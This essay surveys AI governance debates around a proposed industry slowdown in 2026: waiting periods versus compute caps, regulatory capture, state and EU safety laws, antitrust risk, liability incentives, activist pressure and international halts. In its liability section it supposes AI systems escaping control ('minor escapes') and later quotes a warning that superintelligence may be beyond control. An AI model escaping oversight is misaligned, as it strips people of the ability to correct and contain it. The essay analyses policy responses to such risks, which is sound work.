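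In September, Amodei had also considered capping the computing power that companies use for capability research. He now prefers thresholds, because they reward a company for making its models safer, while a cap only slows the company down. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, prefers caps. An agency can enforce a cap by counting computing power, but to enforce a threshold it has to judge whether a model is safe. Lifland expects disputes over those judgements because so little is known about how to measure the risk. Thresholds also bring back the problem Holden Karnofsky saw in Anthropic's old policy, since a company that admits its model has a dangerous ability may have to stop.

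The waiting period is easier to enforce. Suppose a new model does research twice as fast as the old one. During a 60-day wait, the company uses the old model to do work the new one would have done in 30 days, so the wait delays it by 30 days. If the new model is ten times as fast, the delay is 54 days. The rule therefore delays companies most when AI speeds up its own development the most.

Lifland estimates that making every improvement wait 60 to 90 days, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Both figures are medians of very wide ranges. In Gan's race model, even a common rule that added a year left the chance of catastrophe at 47%, so a delay of a few months would probably not be enough if the danger is close to that large.

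Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own, as an experiment, while its CEO, Dario Amodei, is asking for a rule that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days. Someone in a race would likewise accept a longer delay if it applied to everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference between the two waits partly to pressure from investors. Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen its own.

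Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, so it could improve security and alignment. It moved staff to security work, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable models in September. These were exceptions to the general pattern that autumn.

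People disagree about how much the six-week delay matters. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei calls it "very substantial" because US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates, using a model, that it delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because Anthropic's other research continued during the delay. Both could be right, since a company can lose ground to its rivals without delaying dangerous capabilities by much.

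### Would the law protect the big companies?

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks called the plan obvious "regulatory capture". He argues that fixed costs weigh more heavily on small companies. If audits and evaluators cost $20 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.04% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $40 million would spend half.

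The cost to start-ups depends on which companies the law covers. In October, Sacks had objected to a draft bill that classed any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations as frontier, and he said Anthropic had written it. He accepted that some of its ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). A fixed limit covers smaller companies over time as computing gets cheaper. If the price of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs $40 million when the law passes will cost $10 million four years later. Legislators could let an agency raise the limit to account for this.

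VandeHei and Allen reply instead that smaller models can be dangerous too, especially if people can download them and remove their safeguards. This may be true, but it won't reassure Sacks, because it is a reason to make small companies bear the cost.

A better reply is that Amodei has asked for some things that a company trying to capture its regulator would avoid. His plan would let the government stop Anthropic's own training. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and he doesn't want compliance with the law to protect companies from lawsuits.

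Still, a wait that applied equally to everyone would help the leader keep its lead. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, also notes that big US companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage. Critics who want more regulation distrust the companies as well. Discussing an earlier and weaker proposal of Amodei's, Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* argued that AI companies shouldn't write their own rules. The companies' conflict of interest is a good reason to have someone else choose the thresholds, but it is not a good reason to go without them.

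Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. But Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill also has to survive a presidential veto. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.

### Laws already passed

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state, and protect whistleblowers. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) calls the law a good first step but objects that nobody verifies whether companies keep their commitments. If a company discovers a substantial catastrophic risk in a model already on sale, the law does not require it to reduce that risk beyond whatever its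 own framework promises.

New York passed a similar law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. An earlier version was stricter. According to LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, it would have required developers to have "appropriate" safeguards against disasters that kill more than 100 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and would have let the state sue them for $10 million to $30 million. The final law is much closer to California's, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

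The European Union's AI Act, which LawAI calls the first comprehensive legal framework designed specifically for AI, requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide revenue.

Whether a fine changes a company's decision depends heavily on its size. Suppose a company with $50 billion in revenue would lose $500 million by delaying a launch to fix a fault. A $1 million fine wouldn't change its decision even if the company were certain to pay it. The maximum European fine would be $1.5 billion, so the company should delay if it thinks the chance of paying it is more than one in three.

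Anthropic supported the state transparency laws but now thinks they aren't enough. In its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the company asks Congress not to override state laws without passing a federal law at least as strong as the one Anthropic proposes.

### When a joint slowdown may be illegal

Companies that agree to slow down together before a law passes also risk being sued. On September 18, 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement among competitors when they publicly supported slowing AI development.

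US antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products, because customers then pay more or get less. Each company may still decide independently to slow down, even after reading that a rival wants to. The subscribers would therefore have to prove an agreement, and four leaders endorsing an essay is weak evidence of one. But the suit could discourage coordination even if it fails. Plaintiffs who win can collect three times their losses, so company lawyers may advise against even a cautious conversation about speed.

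Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, reports that Congress already had a draft bill for one in September but was about to vote on who pays for data centres' electricity. That same weekend, House Speaker Mike Johnson opposed a moratorium and said the companies were responsible for making AI safe. Congress was thus leaving the companies to solve a coordination problem while the law made it risky for them to coordinate.

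Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce asked in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their caution is understandable, because companies could use safety talks to fix prices. A compulsory waiting period avoids this danger, since the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything.

### Making companies pay for harm

Courts can let a company choose its own precautions but make it pay for the harm it causes. The company that refused a $1 billion precaution against $10 billion of expected harm did so because it would bear only 5% of that harm. If it had to compensate the victims for the rest, the precaution would save it $10 billion, so it would take the precaution even if it cared only about its own interests.

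This works only if the company can pay. The table lists three dangers that a company worth $1 trillion might pose to other people. Each has an expected harm of $10 billion, and the company could remove each for $1 billion.

| Harm if it happens | Chance | Expected compensation | Does the company take the precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 1 in 10 | $10 billion | Yes |
| $100 trillion | 1 in 10,000 | $100 million | No |
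| Everyone dies ($80 quadrillion) | 1 in 8 million | Nothing | No |

A company can't lose more than it owns, so for its owners, a $100 trillion disaster is no worse than a $1 trillion one. If everyone dies, nobody is left to sue, and although the owners and staff would die too, at these odds the expected loss from their deaths and the loss of the company is only about $130,000 in total.

As a partial remedy, the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed awarding extra damages for smaller accidents that could have been catastrophes. Suppose careless training causes 1,000 minor escapes by AI systems for every $100 trillion disaster. A court could add $100 billion to the damages for each minor escape, which this company could pay. Its chance of causing one would be 1 in 10, so its expected payment would again be $10 billion, and it would take the precaution. But the court would have to know that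 the ratio was about 1,000, rather than 10 or a million, and nobody can yet estimate it.

Amodei wants companies to pay when they fail to take reasonable care. What counts as reasonable depends partly on which precautions exist and how much they cost. In 1932, a US appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm because a cheap radio would have warned the crews, even though most tug owners didn't supply radios. Similarly, a company may struggle to defend leaving out a filter against weapons requests now that Anthropic has built one that adds less than 1% to the cost of running a model. A researcher who makes a precaution cheap can therefore put pressure on companies that would rather ignore it.

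Some legislators would reward companies for following safety standards by protecting them from lawsuits. Liccardo, a member of Congress from California, proposes that a federal centre define the best safety practices for each kind of risk and raise the standard as practices improve. Companies whose models met the standard for a risk would be protected from liability for it under state law. This would give companies a strong reason to adopt known methods, but less reason to address dangers the standard doesn't cover. Amodei opposes such protection and also doubts that liability alone is enough, and Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points.

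### Pressure from outside

In November 2025, a writer who had given up on persuading the companies proposed reducing their power. People in AI safety would openly disapprove of anyone who takes a job at an AI company, even to work on alignment. They would ally with the relatively poor majority outside the companies, especially people already harmed by AI, and make amends with those on the left who had complained about such harms for years. They would also support protests, and lawsuits over copyright, misinformation and suicides, where the writer thought a little charitable money might achieve a lot.

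Wei Dai partly agreed about the jobs, because alignment work at a company is almost bound to deal with problems its leaders can already see. But Wei Dai would make exceptions for people who were trying to show their colleagues less visible problems or could give another good reason for their work.

For years, AI safety advocates and AI companies belonged to roughly the same community, and people worried about AI had helped found the leading companies. In 2022, Scott Alexander compared this to oil companies and environmental activists forming one happy "fossil fuel community" whose members went to the same parties.

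Alexander gave several reasons for safety advocates not to fight AI companies. Shaming would do the most damage to the companies that responded to it, which at the time meant OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. If they slowed down, a less careful company could take the lead. He asked whether people would prefer superintelligence from OpenAI in 2040 or from Facebook in 2044. He had made up the dates, and he allowed that a gap of thirty years might change the answer. The companies also paid for safety teams and gave them access to the latest models. And if safety advocates opposed AI research, the ordinary AI researchers they needed to recruit might come to see them as enemies.

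His point about shame still seems right for campaigns aimed at employees. VandeHei and Allen cite reporting that many people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. If social disapproval had kept these people away, the companies would have fewer staff who object. But the argument doesn't apply to pressure that affects every company equally, such as a tax, a law or a refusal to host data centres.

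Outside pressure has had mixed results so far. In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike for about a month outside Anthropic's office to demand that it stop developing powerful AI, but the company continued. Customers had more success in early 2026. Many people deleted ChatGPT in protest after OpenAI announced its agreement with the Pentagon, and within days Altman said the company would add clearer limits on the surveillance of Americans. OpenAI could meet this narrow demand without slowing down.

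Lawsuits have cost companies money. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over its use of pirated books, but that is about four weeks' revenue at $20 billion a year, and the company could go on training models. Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, barred under-18s from open-ended conversations in 2025 after families sued over the deaths of children. It announced its bankruptcy in October 2026, and a buyer then bid just over $32 million for its platform. The lawsuits helped to change the product, but a bankrupt company can't pay much to families who win later.

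The alliance with people already harmed has had the most visible effect in elections, though AI safety advocates did little to organise it. Parekh reports that candidates for governor who campaigned for tougher rules on data centres won in states including Texas, Ohio and Georgia in November 2026. Many of their voters were probably thinking about electricity bills. Such a coalition can restrict AI companies, but it may break up once a company offers to pay for its own power.

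### Many developers, or none

The last part of the November programme was to spread control of AI much more widely, through open research, open training and models that anyone can use. The writer suggested something like the General Public License for software, which lets people use and change a program but requires them to keep the same terms if they distribute their changed version. The writer knew that this would increase some other risks but thought it worthwhile.

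Wei Dai thought the proposal would make almost all the problems on the list worse. It had grown out of the worry that companies would reject a solution to deep questions about ethics, but Wei Dai doubted that the average person cared more about those questions than the head of an AI company did. The writer answered that individuals sometimes do the right thing or can be talked into it, while corporations choose profit practically every time.

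Wei Dai then asked how spreading power would remove market pressure, since many small developers would still have to compete. The writer replied that the pressure comes from the chance of gaining huge power over others, which would make companies race even without investors, and countries too. If nobody could win so much, competition would fall to ordinary levels and leave people some room to behave well.

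The reply depends on how much winning is worth, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose rushing raises a developer's chance of winning by 10 percentage points but exposes it to $20 billion of expected losses. If winning is worth an extra $1 trillion, the expected gain from rushing is $100 billion, so the developer will rush. If everyone shares their models and winning is worth only an extra $50 billion, the expected gain is $5 billion, so it won't. But if winning is still worth an extra $1 trillion, adding developers just means more of them rush. Both effects appear in Gan's model, where extra labs made the race more dangerous and publishing every finding removed the reason to race.

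The writer's answer to Wei Dai works only if spreading AI really does reduce what the winner gains. Sharing models may not be enough, because a company with a million chips can run a thousand times as many copies of a free model as one with a thousand chips. Power would still go to whoever owned the most chips.

Wide access also makes a disaster more likely. If ten organisations control a very dangerous model and each has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe with it, the total risk is about 1%. With 10,000 organisations, catastrophe is almost certain. Open models are much safer if defenders can use them to stop attackers, but then the outcome depends on whether defence is easier than attack.

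Wei Dai considered markets a definite problem and was unsure whether concentrated power was good or bad. This view led to the opposite proposal, to override markets through international agreements and government bans. Several people had made such proposals by late 2026.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September to ban artificial superintelligence. The R Street Institute objects in *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) that the bill would give the government comprehensive control over AI and advanced computing. The November writer could similarly worry that an authority strong enough to stop everyone else from building AI might be tempted to build it itself.

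Lifland would pause US AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the US is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race regardless, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Amodei, who rejects a pause, thinks the right choices can make the risk very small. Much of their disagreement is about time. Lifland thinks learning to align superintelligence with high confidence will take many years, far longer than the US lead over China.

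A slowdown in one country may also slow its rivals a little. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, point out that Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and could steal American methods, so they would have less to copy if US companies slowed down.

Amodei proposes a deal with China that would let both countries pause together if the risks became too high, but he also wants to keep limiting China's access to advanced chips. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* argues that these aims conflict, because China has less reason to sign if it expects the limits to continue anyway. It argues that the best deal would remove the limits. The US would then give up its main way of keeping China behind, so it would need a reliable way to detect cheating.

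Spreading AI widely would make it hard to halt later. Inspectors might be able to watch a few dozen very large data centres, but they couldn't recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

### What still depends on alignment research

A government could enforce a waiting period or a cap on computing without knowing anything about alignment. Either would still help mainly by giving researchers time, which is why slowing down helps in Gan's model. Thresholds depend on research more directly, because an agency that can't tell whether a dangerous model is under control has to either block every model that reaches the threshold or guess which ones to approve.

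Outside pressure can limit data centres or win compensation for authors without any progress on alignment. Spreading power widely would need the most progress, because alignment methods would have to be cheap enough for thousands of developers to use and very hard for users to remove.

Governments mainly need to check on each other to begin an international halt, but ending it safely also requires knowing how to control what companies would build next. Alignment alone might not give them enough control. On the day Amodei's second essay came out, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence may become compared with people, which would rise only as companies proved their safeguards. They warned that even if an AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". According to Parekh, they didn't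 say who would enforce the limits.
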